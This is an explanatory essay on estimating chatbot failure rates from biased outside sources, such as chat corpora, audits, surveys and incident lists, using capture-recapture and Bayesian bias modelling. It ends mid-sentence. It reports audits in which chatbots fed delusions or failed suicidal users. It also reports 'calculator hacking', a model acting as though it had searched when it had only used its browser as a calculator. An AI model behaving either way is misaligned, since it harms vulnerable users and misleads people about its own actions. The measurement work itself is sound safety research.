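# Combining biased outside sources to bound how often a chatbot fails

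## The failure rate and the outside sources that bear on it

A chatbot's failure rate is the share of its conversations in which it misbehaves in a predefined way, such as failing to discourage a user who talks of suicide. The company that runs the chatbot can search its logs for such failures. Regulators, academics and journalists mostly have no logs, so they rely on scattered evidence from public collections of chats, researchers' own tests, user surveys and incident reports. All of these sources are biased in some direction. Epidemiologists have long worked with similar evidence, and in 2026 a few research groups tried to apply their methods to AI.

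*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) words the suicide question so that it could in principle be answered. Among conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per calendar year does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them? This wording specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period, and changing any of these changes the answer.

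### Counts and denominators

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a denominator. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations in a week, 500 of them touch on suicide, and it fails only in 40 of those. Its failure rate is 0.004% over all conversations and 8% over conversations about suicide. A reader who isn't told the denominator could be off by a factor of 2,000. Here, "failure rate" on its own means the rate over all conversations in a stated period, and a rate over any narrower group has to name that group.

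Published figures also depend on what is counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures measure how often the subject comes up, not how often the chatbot fails, though calculating a failure rate of this kind would require one of them.

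What outsiders usually have on the failures themselves is a count of reports, and a count of reports mixes three things: how much people use the system, how often it fails per use, and how likely a failure is to end up in a report. As a formula,

C = N × r × q,

where C is the number of reports, N the number of conversations, r the failure rate and q the chance that a failure produces a report. (False reports and duplicates would add a further term.) Mengesha and colleagues separate these factors, and so do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

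If reports about a chatbot double in a year, twice as many people may have used it, it may have become twice as likely to fail, or a famous lawsuit may have made journalists twice as likely to cover a failure. Several changes can also combine. The count would double if the company halved the failure rate while use tripled and the probability of reporting a failure rose by a third. Even if the number of conversations N is known exactly, the count fixes only the product of the failure rate r and the probability q that a failure is reported. For the same N, a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations, with one failure in a million reported, produces the same count as one that fails once in 100,000 conversations, with one failure in 10,000 reported.

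Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods avoids part of the problem, since a constant chance of reporting cancels out of the ratio. The arithmetic is right, but the chance may not stay constant. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the recent rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts press coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share while others are losing it. Some of that shift must come from real changes in harm and some from editors' changing interests, and the counts alone are not enough to separate the two.

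### Where the denominators come from

Of the three factors, only N has published figures, and they are rough. In a few fields, a regulator collects the denominator. For example, Abraham and colleagues could divide incidents with self-driving cars by the autonomous miles recorded by California's motor vehicle department. For deepfakes, they had to use the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight.

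Chatbots are somewhere in between, because companies announce how many users they have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025, and a year later the company's product lead gave 1.2 billion to Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*. But a weekly user may have one conversation a week or fifty. Converting users to conversations requires a usage figure, and the outside evidence for one is thin. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The donors averaged 461 conversations over 714 days, or between four and five a week. They were heavy users by design, since the study admitted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. If all 1.2 billion weekly users matched the donors, ChatGPT would hold more than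 five billion conversations a week; if each had only one conversation, it would hold 1.2 billion. An error of that size in N would change the estimated failure rate by the same factor.

Company figures also have gaps. The usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover individual plans but not business accounts. Estimating a national figure across all chatbots requires scaling ChatGPT's users by the share who live in the country and then by ChatGPT's share of web traffic, as Mengesha and colleagues did for the United States. Each step requires another guess.

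### Four kinds of source

Public chat corpora are the outside sources most similar to the logs. WildChat, which researchers use widely, contains transcripts from people who received free access to ChatGPT on a public website after agreeing to anonymous collection of their conversations. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses a release that covers April 2023 to July 2025 and omits conversations flagged as toxic. Unlike a list of complaints, a corpus like this includes conversations that went well, so it provides the denominator for a failure rate.

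WildChat's weakness is that its users may not be typical of chatbot users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the WildChat users' tasks looked like those of Copilot's most active users. They also found many near-identical prompts that seemed to come from software rather than people. Karnam and colleagues found that even WildChat users who met the study's thresholds for heavy use averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, against 6.0 in the donated histories. They add that people may behave differently when they know that strangers will read the transcript. These differences probably make the estimate too low for failures around suicide, because a person in distress has reason to avoid a site that publishes chats, and the cases that reached the news often ran to thousands of messages.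 For a failure such as a wrong translation, the estimate could be too high or too low.

Analysts then trim the corpus further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 478,498 English transcripts in WildChat, drops those that met an immediate refusal or were tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and samples 100,000 of the rest. This is a sensible way to study ordinary use, but the resulting failure rate has a different denominator from a rate over all the transcripts.

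In an audit, the researcher supplies the prompts. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudo-science, had another language model play the user for 20 turns, and graded the replies of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 over 56 conversations. An audit can test rare and dangerous situations that seldom appear in a corpus, but it measures the failure rate only within the conversations the auditor chose. If conversations fall into types, the overall rate is the sum over types of (share of conversations of that type) × (failure rate within that type), and an audit helps estimate only the failure rates within types. Because auditors pick situations likely to cause failures, the failure rate in an audit will generally be higher than the overall rate.

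The direction of the bias can vary, however. Kirgis and colleagues tested each model on the chat website and through the API, the channel that software uses. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction. When the researchers tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour reversed.

Company tests have the same limit. OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 91% compliance with its own standard on more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. It chose those conversations because they tend to draw out bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.15% of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning is therefore unreliable, although the 2026 estimate by Mengesha and colleagues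 rests on a product of this sort.

Surveys can reach users of any chatbot, including the many whose conversations will never be published, but they depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. Karnam and colleagues note that respondents systematically under-report uses they find embarrassing. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 reported using AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and another survey two months later in which 32% of US adults reported having used chatbots for health information of any kind. The first figure is higher even though it covers a narrower and more frequent use. The first survey's younger sample and differences in wording may explain part of this, but the gap is a reason to be careful with either number.

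Counting failures by survey is harder still, because respondents have to recognise a failure to report it. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 responses to a web form that a support group ran for people harmed by chatbot use and for their relatives and friends. Relatives and friends mentioned social isolation more often than the affected people did, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight by 38 points. The two groups described different cases, so differences in severity may explain some of the gap. The researchers also point out that a person in a delusional episode is poorly able to notice it. Since everyone who filled in the form had a harm to report, it is as much a collection of incidents as a survey, and Morrin and colleagues say it gives no estimate of prevalence.

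Incident reports are the fourth kind of outside source. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's automated news monitor held 9,218. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case must pass to enter either one: the harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's scope. If half of the cases reaching each stage passed it, one in 64 would be recorded. A shocking reply to an American user that spreads on social media passes easily, but slow harm to people far from the English-language press is mostly lost. If a chatbot answers a suicidal message badly and the user tells no one, journalists have nothing to find. Incident reports therefore undercount failures and overrepresent dramatic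 ones.

The four kinds of source do not even count the same thing, since one yields conversations, another test prompts, another people and another events.

### Sampling error and bias

Each of these sources has two kinds of uncertainty, and only one of them shrinks as data accumulate. If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about ten failures, but chance will often make that seven or thirteen, and the estimated rate will usually fall between 0.04% and 0.16%. The standard error, or typical size of the miss, is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the failure rate and n is the number of conversations. With a million conversations, the range narrows to between 0.094% and 0.106%.

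If the sample instead comes from a corpus whose users meet failures half as often as the chatbot's users overall, the estimate settles around 0.05%. With a million conversations, the interval around that estimate is very narrow, and the true value lies well outside it. In this example, the bias equals the standard error at about 2,000 conversations, and further data mostly narrows the interval around the wrong value.

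Graders introduce bias, as users do. If 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal intent, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. The measured share is then 1.1%, more than seven times the true share of 0.15%. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures by comparing them to tests for rare diseases.

Outsiders can rarely measure how large such biases are, because doing so requires the logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI were able to measure them in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For each of three models, they took 100,000 random WildChat conversations, had the model write a new final reply, and compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in real ChatGPT traffic after release. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average,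 and estimates made the same way from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75. Both errors are partly due to chance, because a misbehaviour that occurs three times in 100,000 conversations gives only about three cases to count. A factor of two or three is a decent result for a public corpus that old, but it comes from chats with one company's product and may not carry over to others.

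Williams and colleagues made their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 on calculator hacking, their term for the model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Using OpenAI's own traffic, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the live product, which a larger sample would not have removed. Their benchmark also excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data.

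### Floors and ceilings

Even when the size of a bias is unknown, it may be possible to set a lower limit (a floor) and an upper limit (a ceiling) on the failure rate. These limits differ from the ends of a confidence interval, which accounts for chance but assumes that the sample represents the whole population.

A floor on the failure rate is easier to obtain than a ceiling. If investigators have verified sixty failures in a year, dividing sixty by the largest plausible number of conversations that year gives a floor. With 300 billion conversations, the floor is one in five billion, which is close to useless. It is valid only if each of the sixty is a real failure under the definition, happened in that year and was counted once.

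Incident reports alone can't put the upper bound on the failure rate below 100%, because they contain no evidence about conversations in which nothing went wrong. Sometimes the definition of the failure gives a tighter bound. For example, a chatbot can fail to discourage suicide only in a conversation where suicide comes up. If 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations, at most 0.15% of weekly users can encounter this failure in a given week, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million. But the 0.15% is OpenAI's figure and counts only explicit signs of suicidal intent, so the upper bound is higher if OpenAI's detector misses people or if some users show only implicit signs.

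## Estimating unseen failures from the overlap between lists

If sixty failures have been verified, the true number is at least sixty, but it could be a hundred or a million. Capture–recapture estimates the true number from two or more incomplete lists of the same kind of event. An analyst counts the events that appear on more than one list and uses that count to estimate how many appear on none. With three or more lists, the method is usually called multiple-systems estimation.

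Some of the most experienced users of this method estimate war deaths. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose estimates have been presented to truth commissions and international criminal tribunals, works from lists that churches, officials and campaigners compiled for their own purposes. None of these lists is a random sample, because some witnesses live where no interviewer goes and others talk only to an organisation they trust. HRDAG writes in *Using MSE to Estimate Unobserved Events* that "what we don't know is often quite different from what we do know". *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) points out that merging the lists and deleting the duplicates gives only a minimum count. According to HRDAG's series of posts *Multiple Systems Estimation*, samples like these support conclusions about a whole population only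 if their overlaps are analysed.

A complete list would contain every entry on any other list, while two lists that each covered a tiny fraction of a very large number of events would share almost nothing. Real lists fall between these extremes, and their overlap indicates where. In *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes use a case from Peru to show that the pattern of overlap matters more than the length of the added lists. The truth commission's own list held about three-quarters of the documented cases there, and two other lists added only about 6,000.

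The method dates from the 1890s, when the Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen studied young plaice moving into the Limfjord. The basic formula is still named after him. A researcher marks some fish, releases them and looks at a later catch; if a tenth of that catch is marked, the marked fish are about a tenth of the stock. *Capture-recapture methods in epidemiology*, a review, mentions a related, earlier approach by Laplace. Sekar and Deming applied the idea to people in 1949, to estimate birth and death rates and the share of births and deaths that were registered. Epidemiologists now use it to check how complete disease registers are, and the US Census Bureau uses it to improve its population count, HRDAG reports. In 1972 the statistician Stephen Fienberg proposed a way to model dependence among several lists. Patrick Ball, a statistician at HRDAG, later applied the method to war deaths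 in Guatemala, where three sources together documented more than 54,000 killings and he estimated a total of more than 132,000.

### Two lists

Suppose a newspaper and a helpline each compile a list of one chatbot's failures in the same year, using the same definition. The newspaper has n1 = 120 entries and the helpline has n2 = 90. The lists share m = 18 failures. Nobody knows N, the total number of failures.

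The helpline's entries provide a test of the newspaper's coverage. Of the 90 failures known to the helpline, the newspaper has 18, or 20%. If the newspaper also has 20% of the failures unknown to the helpline, then its 120 entries are 20% of all failures, and the total is 600. HRDAG derives the same result from probabilities. A failure's chance of being on the newspaper's list is n1/N and its chance of being on the helpline's list is n2/N. If the lists are independent, its chance of being on both is the product of the two, and that product should equal m/N. Solving for N gives

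N = n1 × n2 / m = 120 × 90 / 18 = 600.

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 18 = 192 different failures, so the estimate implies that 408 are on neither. The same figure comes from multiplying the 102 failures only on the newspaper's list by the 72 only on the helpline's, and dividing by the 18 on both.

With an overlap this small, luck matters a good deal. Had the lists shared 14 failures, the estimate would have been 771; had they shared 22, it would have been 491. A shortfall of four raises the estimate by more than a surplus of four lowers it, so the formula runs high on average, and with no overlap at all it gives infinity. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction for small samples:

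N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 91 / 19 − 1 ≈ 579.

The usual standard error for this estimate is about 106. Even if every assumption behind the formula holds, the 95% interval runs from roughly 370 to 790.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used the two-list formula to estimate how many killings by police in 2003–2009 and 2011 were missing from two databases. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) reports that 1,681 killings were in both databases, 1,939 were only in one and 1,704 were only in the other. Multiplying 1,939 by 1,704 and dividing by 1,681 gives 1,966 killings in neither. The Bureau split the data into subgroups and added up the estimates, which gave 2,103. Lum and Ball think 2,103 is probably too low, because a killing that made the news was more likely to enter both databases.

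### The four classic conditions

The two-list formula assumes a closed population, correct matching between lists, independence between the lists and an equal chance of capture. These assumptions have changed little since the method's early days, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, still starts from them.

The assumption of a closed population is the easiest to meet. In HRDAG's example, reports collected in 2012 about deaths in 2010 can't change how many people died in 2010. The population of chatbot failures is also closed if its definition fixes the year, product and country, and both lists cover all three. A helpline that takes calls only from Britain and a newspaper that covers the whole world would sample different populations.

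Matching is correct when the analyst recognises every failure that appears on both lists and never mistakes two failures for one. In the example, missing six of the 18 shared entries would raise the estimate from 600 to 900. False matches lower the estimate. HRDAG notes that a third list allows analysts to model some departures from the other two conditions below, but still requires correct matching.

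Independence means that being on the newspaper's list makes a failure neither more nor less likely to be on the helpline's. If the newspaper gets its stories from the helpline, the lists share more entries than independent lists would, so the estimate is too low.

Equal chance of capture seems the hardest condition for incident reports to meet, since an English-speaking teenager's case is far more likely to reach a journalist than an old man's in Jakarta. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes argue that unequal chances often don't matter, because "the only information that matters for MSE estimation is the relationship between lists". They imagine one organisation that mostly records victims who lived near its office and another that mostly records older victims. If age has nothing to do with where people lived, the two-list formula still works.

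Suppose a chatbot fails 1,600 times. Half of the failures are in English, and half of those in each language group involve teenagers. A newspaper records 40% of the failures in English and 10% of the rest. A helpline records 40% of the failures involving teenagers and 10% of the rest. Each list has 400 entries, and neither is a fair sample. For example, four-fifths of the newspaper's entries are in English, compared with half of all failures. The lists share 100 failures on average, and 400 × 400 / 100 gives the correct total of 1,600.

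The formula underestimates the total when both lists favour the same failures. If the helpline also recorded 40% of the failures in English and 10% of the rest, the lists would share 136 entries and the formula would give about 1,180. Stratification, which means making a separate estimate for each group, corrects this. The estimates are 320 × 320 / 128 = 800 for English and 80 × 80 / 8 = 800 for the other languages, which again add up to 1,600. Ball and others divided Peru into 59 geographic strata for this reason. But an analyst can stratify only by traits that the lists record, and each further split leaves fewer shared entries in each group. The other languages already have only eight.

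### Three lists

With two lists, an analyst can count the failures only on the first, only on the second, and on both. Lum and Ball point out that these three counts must be used to estimate four unknowns: the number of failures on neither list, the coverage of each list, and the strength of the dependence between the lists. The counts can't identify all four, so the analyst has to supply the dependence from outside the data, usually by assuming there is none.

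A third list, such as complaints to a regulator, adds more information than unknowns. Every failure falls into one of eight cells, and the analyst can count the failures in seven of them. In the symbols below, 1 means the failure is on the list in that position and 0 means it isn't.

| Cell | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n100 | yes | no | no | 80 |
| n010 | no | yes | no | 60 |
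| n001 | no | no | yes | 50 |
| n110 | yes | yes | no | 12 |
| n101 | yes | no | yes | 10 |
| n011 | no | yes | yes | 8 |
| n111 | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| n000 | no | no | no | unknown |

The seven known cells add up to 224 failures. To estimate the eighth, most analysts use a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of terms:

log m(ijk) = u + u1·i + u2·j + u3·k + u12·ij + u13·ik + u23·jk

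Here m(ijk) is the expected count, and i, j and k are each 1 if a failure is on the corresponding list and 0 otherwise. For failures on no list, every term except u drops out, so u is the logarithm of the expected number of unseen failures. The terms u1, u2 and u3 reflect how much each list covers. The term u12 measures dependence between lists 1 and 2. It is zero if they are independent and positive if a failure on one is more likely to be on the other.

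This model has seven terms, as many as there are counts to estimate them from. A complete model would need an eighth term, u123, to describe how the dependence between two lists changes according to whether a failure is on the third. *Investigation and estimation of the prevalence of drug addicts in Xichang, china*, which uses this method, explains that seven filled cells aren't enough to estimate that term. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) also stops at the pair terms. Analysts assume the eighth term is zero, and more data from the same three lists can't show whether that is correct.

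Setting it to zero amounts to saying that the dependence between lists 1 and 2 is equally strong among failures on list 3 and among failures off it. The odds ratio measures that strength, with 1 meaning independence. Among failures on list 3 it is

(n111 × n001) / (n101 × n011) = (4 × 50) / (10 × 8) = 2.5.

Among failures off list 3 it is (n110 × n000) / (n100 × n010), or 12 × n000 / 4,800. This equals 2.5 when n000 is 1,000. Rearranged, the general formula is

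n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011),

and the example gives 960,000 / 960 = 1,000 unseen failures. With the 224 on the lists, the total is 1,224.

Two-list estimates from the same data are less than half the three-list estimate of 1,224. The three lists have 106, 84 and 72 entries. Lists 1 and 2 share 16, which gives a total of about 557; lists 1 and 3 share 14, which gives 545; and lists 2 and 3 share 12, which gives 504. The two-list formula treats all overlap as evidence of good coverage. Under the three-list model, much of the overlap comes from dependence between the lists, meaning that some failures are more likely to appear on several of them, perhaps because they were more dramatic. If there are 1,224 failures, independent lists of 106 and 84 entries would share about seven, not 16, so the two-list formula makes the lists look far more complete than they are.

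Rough agreement among the estimates from the three pairs doesn't show that they are accurate, because positive dependence of similar strength in every pair would bias them all downward by a similar amount.

The three-list estimate is proportional to n111, the number of failures on all three lists, so it is sensitive to small changes in that count. If n111 were 2 instead of 4, the estimate of unseen failures would fall from 1,000 to 500, and if it were zero, the estimate would be zero. A count with an expected value of 4 comes out at 2 or lower about 24% of the time by chance, so two journalists failing to notice two cases could halve the estimate.

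### Choosing among models

An analyst doesn't have to keep all three pair terms. Each can stay or go, which makes eight possible models, and *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* fitted all eight to French records of infected children. For the chatbot example they give these results:

| Pair terms in the model | Unseen failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|
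| none | 340 | 564 |
| one | 345 to 363 | 569 to 587 |
| two | 375 to 400 | 599 to 624 |
| all three | 1,000 | 1,224 |

The range reflects which pair terms the model includes. The common way to choose a model, which HRDAG used for many years, is to take the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that adds a penalty for each term to a measure of how badly the model fits the counts. In the example, the model with no pair terms predicts two failures on all three lists, where there are four, and its other six predictions are within two of the actual counts. Adding all three pair terms improves the fit by about 2 points but adds about 16 points in penalties. BIC therefore strongly favors the model with no pair terms, which gives the estimate of 564.

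It would do so even if the full model were true. The counts in the example are exactly what the full model predicts for 1,224 failures, but the simplest model is still chosen because 224 records with so few shared entries are not enough to detect the dependence. Wesson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*, ran simulations with three lists because of this sort of problem, and warn that choosing the wrong model can produce implausible totals.

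Ball (2016), in *Computing Multiple Systems Estimation in R*, uses four lists of killings to estimate how many people were killed in the Ixil region of Guatemala between April 1982 and July 1983. The lists document 1,530 deaths, of which 1,233 are on a single list and only two are on all four. The ten log-linear models with the best BIC scores give totals between 2,228 and 2,688. The best-scoring model gives 2,331, but the scores are so close that Ball sees no good reason to trust it over the next one. He adds that a confidence interval from that model alone would be too narrow, because it would leave out the uncertainty about which model to use.

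Bayesian model averaging combines the estimates of several models instead of relying on one. The analyst assigns each model a prior probability, updates it according to how well the model accounts for the counts, and averages the models' estimates, weighted by the updated probabilities. If two equally credible models disagree, the averaged distribution is wide or has two peaks. For the Guatemalan data, Ball gets a median of 2,356 and a 95% interval from 2,072 to 2,756.

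He then tries a latent class model, which sorts the deaths into unobserved groups and treats the lists as independent within each group. It gives 2,360, with a slightly wider interval of 1,998 to 2,828. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle prefer this kind of model for war deaths because they think most dependence between lists comes from differences among victims, which the model represents directly.

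Averaging can only weigh the models that the analyst includes. *Capture-Recapture Estimation using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Johndrow, Lum and Ball, 2015) describes the software behind Ball's figure. The software covers decomposable models, a family whose probabilities are easy to compute exactly. With three lists, that family excludes the model with all three pair terms. For the chatbot example, the software would average over seven models whose individual estimates lie between 564 and 624, and would give the 1,224 estimate no weight. An outsider who saw only the averaged result might mistake its interval for the full uncertainty.

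More fundamentally, a model's weight depends on how well it fits the cells that have counts. Two models can fit those cells equally well and disagree about the empty one, and Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle accept that the lists alone cannot show which is right.

Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes defend this assumption. Six lists give 63 observable patterns of presence and absence, and 62 of them include absence from at least one list. Absence from all six is one more such pattern. To reject the assumption, they argue, someone would have to believe that events missing from all six lists differ in kind from events missing from only five. This is persuasive for deaths in a war, because nearly every death has a witness or a relative who might report it.

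It is less persuasive for chatbots, because if a user tells nobody about a bad reply, no list can record it. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier suggested estimating only the events whose chance of appearing on some list exceeds a stated threshold. For a chatbot, this would give the number of reportable failures, and the total number of failures would be higher by an unknown amount.

### From a count to a failure rate

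Capture–recapture estimates the number of failures rather than the rate, but the rate is easy to calculate when the total number of conversations is known. Software engineers have long had two inspectors examine the same code independently, then used the overlap between the defects they find to estimate how many both missed. Two reviewers could do the same with a fixed set of chatbot transcripts. If they read the same 10,000 conversations and flagged 120 and 90 failures, with 18 in common, the estimate would be 120 × 90 / 18 = 600 failures, or 6% of the set. This would correct for the reviewers' oversights but not for the way the transcripts were chosen.

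Reviewers don't always have to match individual failures. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that if two inspectors each count defects in the same items, the covariance between their counts, which measures how much the counts rise and fall together, can replace the overlap. The true average number of defects per item is the product of the inspectors' average counts divided by this covariance. If one inspector finds 4 defects per item on average, the other finds 7 and the covariance is 2.8, the true average is 10. In their simulations with those values, the standard deviation of the estimate was about 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500. The result requires that the inspectors work independently and that defects occur at random with the same average in every item. Chatbot conversations would probably fail the second condition,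 since some go wrong from beginning to end and most don't go wrong at all.

Analysts who use outside lists also need to be careful about what each entry counts, because a chatbot can fail the same user many times. HRDAG is cautious about applying the method to non-lethal abuses because a person can suffer them repeatedly but can die only once. It thinks analysts might be able to estimate the number of victims, but that the number of abuses per victim would be very hard to estimate. A helpline list with one entry per caller and a newspaper list with one entry per story would have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a malware campaign a single record however many victims it had, and warns that its counts don't measure incidence or prevalence. A total estimated from such records would be a number of campaigns, so dividing it by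 a number of conversations wouldn't give a meaningful failure rate.

If every entry is one failed conversation, dividing the estimated failures by the total number of conversations gives a failure rate, but that total is known only roughly. The earlier estimate for ChatGPT is between 62 billion and 260 billion conversations a year. If the 1,224 failures in the example were ChatGPT's for a year, the rate would be one in 51 million conversations at the low end of use and one in 212 million at the high end. The uncertainty about use changes the rate by a factor of about four, while the choice between the simplest model and the fullest changes it by a factor of about two.

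## Modelling the bias of each source in one Bayesian estimate

Capture–recapture works only on lists, and among the outside sources on chatbots, only incident reports usually come as lists. Events in a corpus of anonymous transcripts can't be matched to those in a survey, and an audit's conversations don't involve real users. Evidence synthesis can combine sources that share no events, as long as each source bears on the same unknown quantity, such as the failure rate, and the analyst states how far off each source is likely to be.

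Health researchers developed the approach for quantities that nobody can measure directly. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017), following a 2006 paper by Ades and Sutton, describes it as combining "multiple, disparate and imperfect sources of evidence" in one statistical model. British health officials have used such a model since 2005 to estimate how many people have HIV without knowing it.

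A Bayesian synthesis can include every source, with a stated allowance for each one's bias. A critic who thinks an allowance is too small can change it and run the model again. Without such a model, some analysts exclude biased sources, while others include them and report only the sampling error, in effect assuming that the bias is zero. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) object to both practices in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. They argue that a quality threshold is arbitrary and leaves the biases of the studies above it in the result.

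### The model

Let θ be the failure rate over all conversations. Source i contains n_i conversations, of which y_i are failures. If p_i is the failure rate that an unlimited amount of data from source i would show, then y_i varies around n_i × p_i by chance, like the number of heads in n_i tosses of a lopsided coin. A bias parameter b_i connects p_i to θ:

logit p_i = logit θ + b_i

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A failure rate of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. Adding 0.69 to the logit doubles the odds and subtracting 0.69 halves them, and the resulting probability stays between 0 and 1. For rare failures the odds and the rate are nearly equal, so b_i is approximately the logarithm of the factor by which source i overstates the failure rate.

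The data from source i can determine only the sum of logit θ and b_i. To separate the two, the analyst gives b_i a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about the bias before seeing the counts. This is usually a normal distribution with mean m_i and standard deviation τ_i. The failure rate θ also gets a prior, often a nearly flat one that favours no value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible combination of values by the probability of the observed counts under that combination, then rescales the results to add up to one. The result is the posterior, a distribution that describes the remaining uncertainty.

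Turner and colleagues get their bias priors from assessors. An assessor reads a study, fills in a checklist of possible biases and marks a range for each, chosen so that the true bias is twice as likely to lie inside the range as outside it. People judge these ranges better than ranges that are almost certain to contain the true bias. The method treats each range as one standard deviation either side of the mean, on the logarithmic scale.

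Suppose a public corpus contains 40 failures in 100,000 conversations, and a collection of donated chat histories contains 24 in 12,000. The assessors expect the corpus to understate the failure rate, and they expect the donated histories, which come from heavy users, to overstate it.

| | Public corpus | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|
| Raw failure rate | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| Assessors' range for the source's odds, as a multiple of the true odds | 0.3 to 1.2 | 1 to 4 |
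| Middle of the range on the log scale | 0.6 | 2 |
| Failure rate after dividing by the middle | 0.067% | 0.10% |

The two sources are incompatible if sampling error is the only error considered, because the 95% interval is then 0.03% to 0.05% for the corpus and 0.13% to 0.30% for the histories. With the bias priors and a flat prior on logit θ, the combined estimate is 0.08%, with a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.22%. The combined interval is wide mainly because each bias could plausibly be half or twice its expected size.

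A source can inform θ without measuring it directly. A survey can inform the share of conversations that are about suicide, an audit can inform the failure rate within them, and the model multiplies the two. If the share is known to within a factor of 2 and the failure rate to within a factor of 3, and the two errors are independent, the product is known to within a factor of about 3.7. The model can also use incident reports if it includes the chance that a failure leads to a report. But if that chance might be anything from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the reports will hardly change the estimate.

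### How assessors judge bias

Turner and colleagues separate internal bias, which comes from flaws in how a study was run, from external bias, which comes from differences between the study's question and the question of interest. For a corpus of chats, a careless grader would cause internal bias, and an unusual set of users or an outdated version of the chatbot would cause external bias. Different people can assess the two biases. Those assessing external bias need only a description of the study's design and should not see its results.

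Their example is an injection that prevents pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the eight comparative studies was a randomised trial, and several compared the treated women with women from earlier years. A conventional pooled analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46), meaning that the injection cut the odds of forming antibodies by 72%. Four assessors then judged the biases in every study. With their judgements included as priors, the odds ratio became 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56), and the variance of the estimate almost tripled. The adjustment affected the largest study, of more than 6,000 women, the most. After adjustment for only some of the biases, it carried as much information as an unbiased study with a quarter as many events.

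For each study, this method took each assessor an hour of elicitation and at least an hour of preparation, and one person needed at least three more hours to fill in the checklist. A quicker method weights studies by their design. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a version that gives a randomised trial a weight of 1, a registry study 0.5 and a case series 0.2. Fixed weights don't account for the direction of bias, which for chatbots is often all that outsiders can guess, as it is for an audit.

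An assessor also doesn't have to accept a source as relevant. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, a study of diet and body fat, an assessor who considered research on adults irrelevant to children could mark a very wide range, which in effect gave the adult studies no weight.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Nobody reads 100,000 transcripts by hand. Most counts of failures come from a classifier, often another language model, which misses some failures and flags some harmless conversations. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The apparent rate, the share of all conversations that it flags, is then

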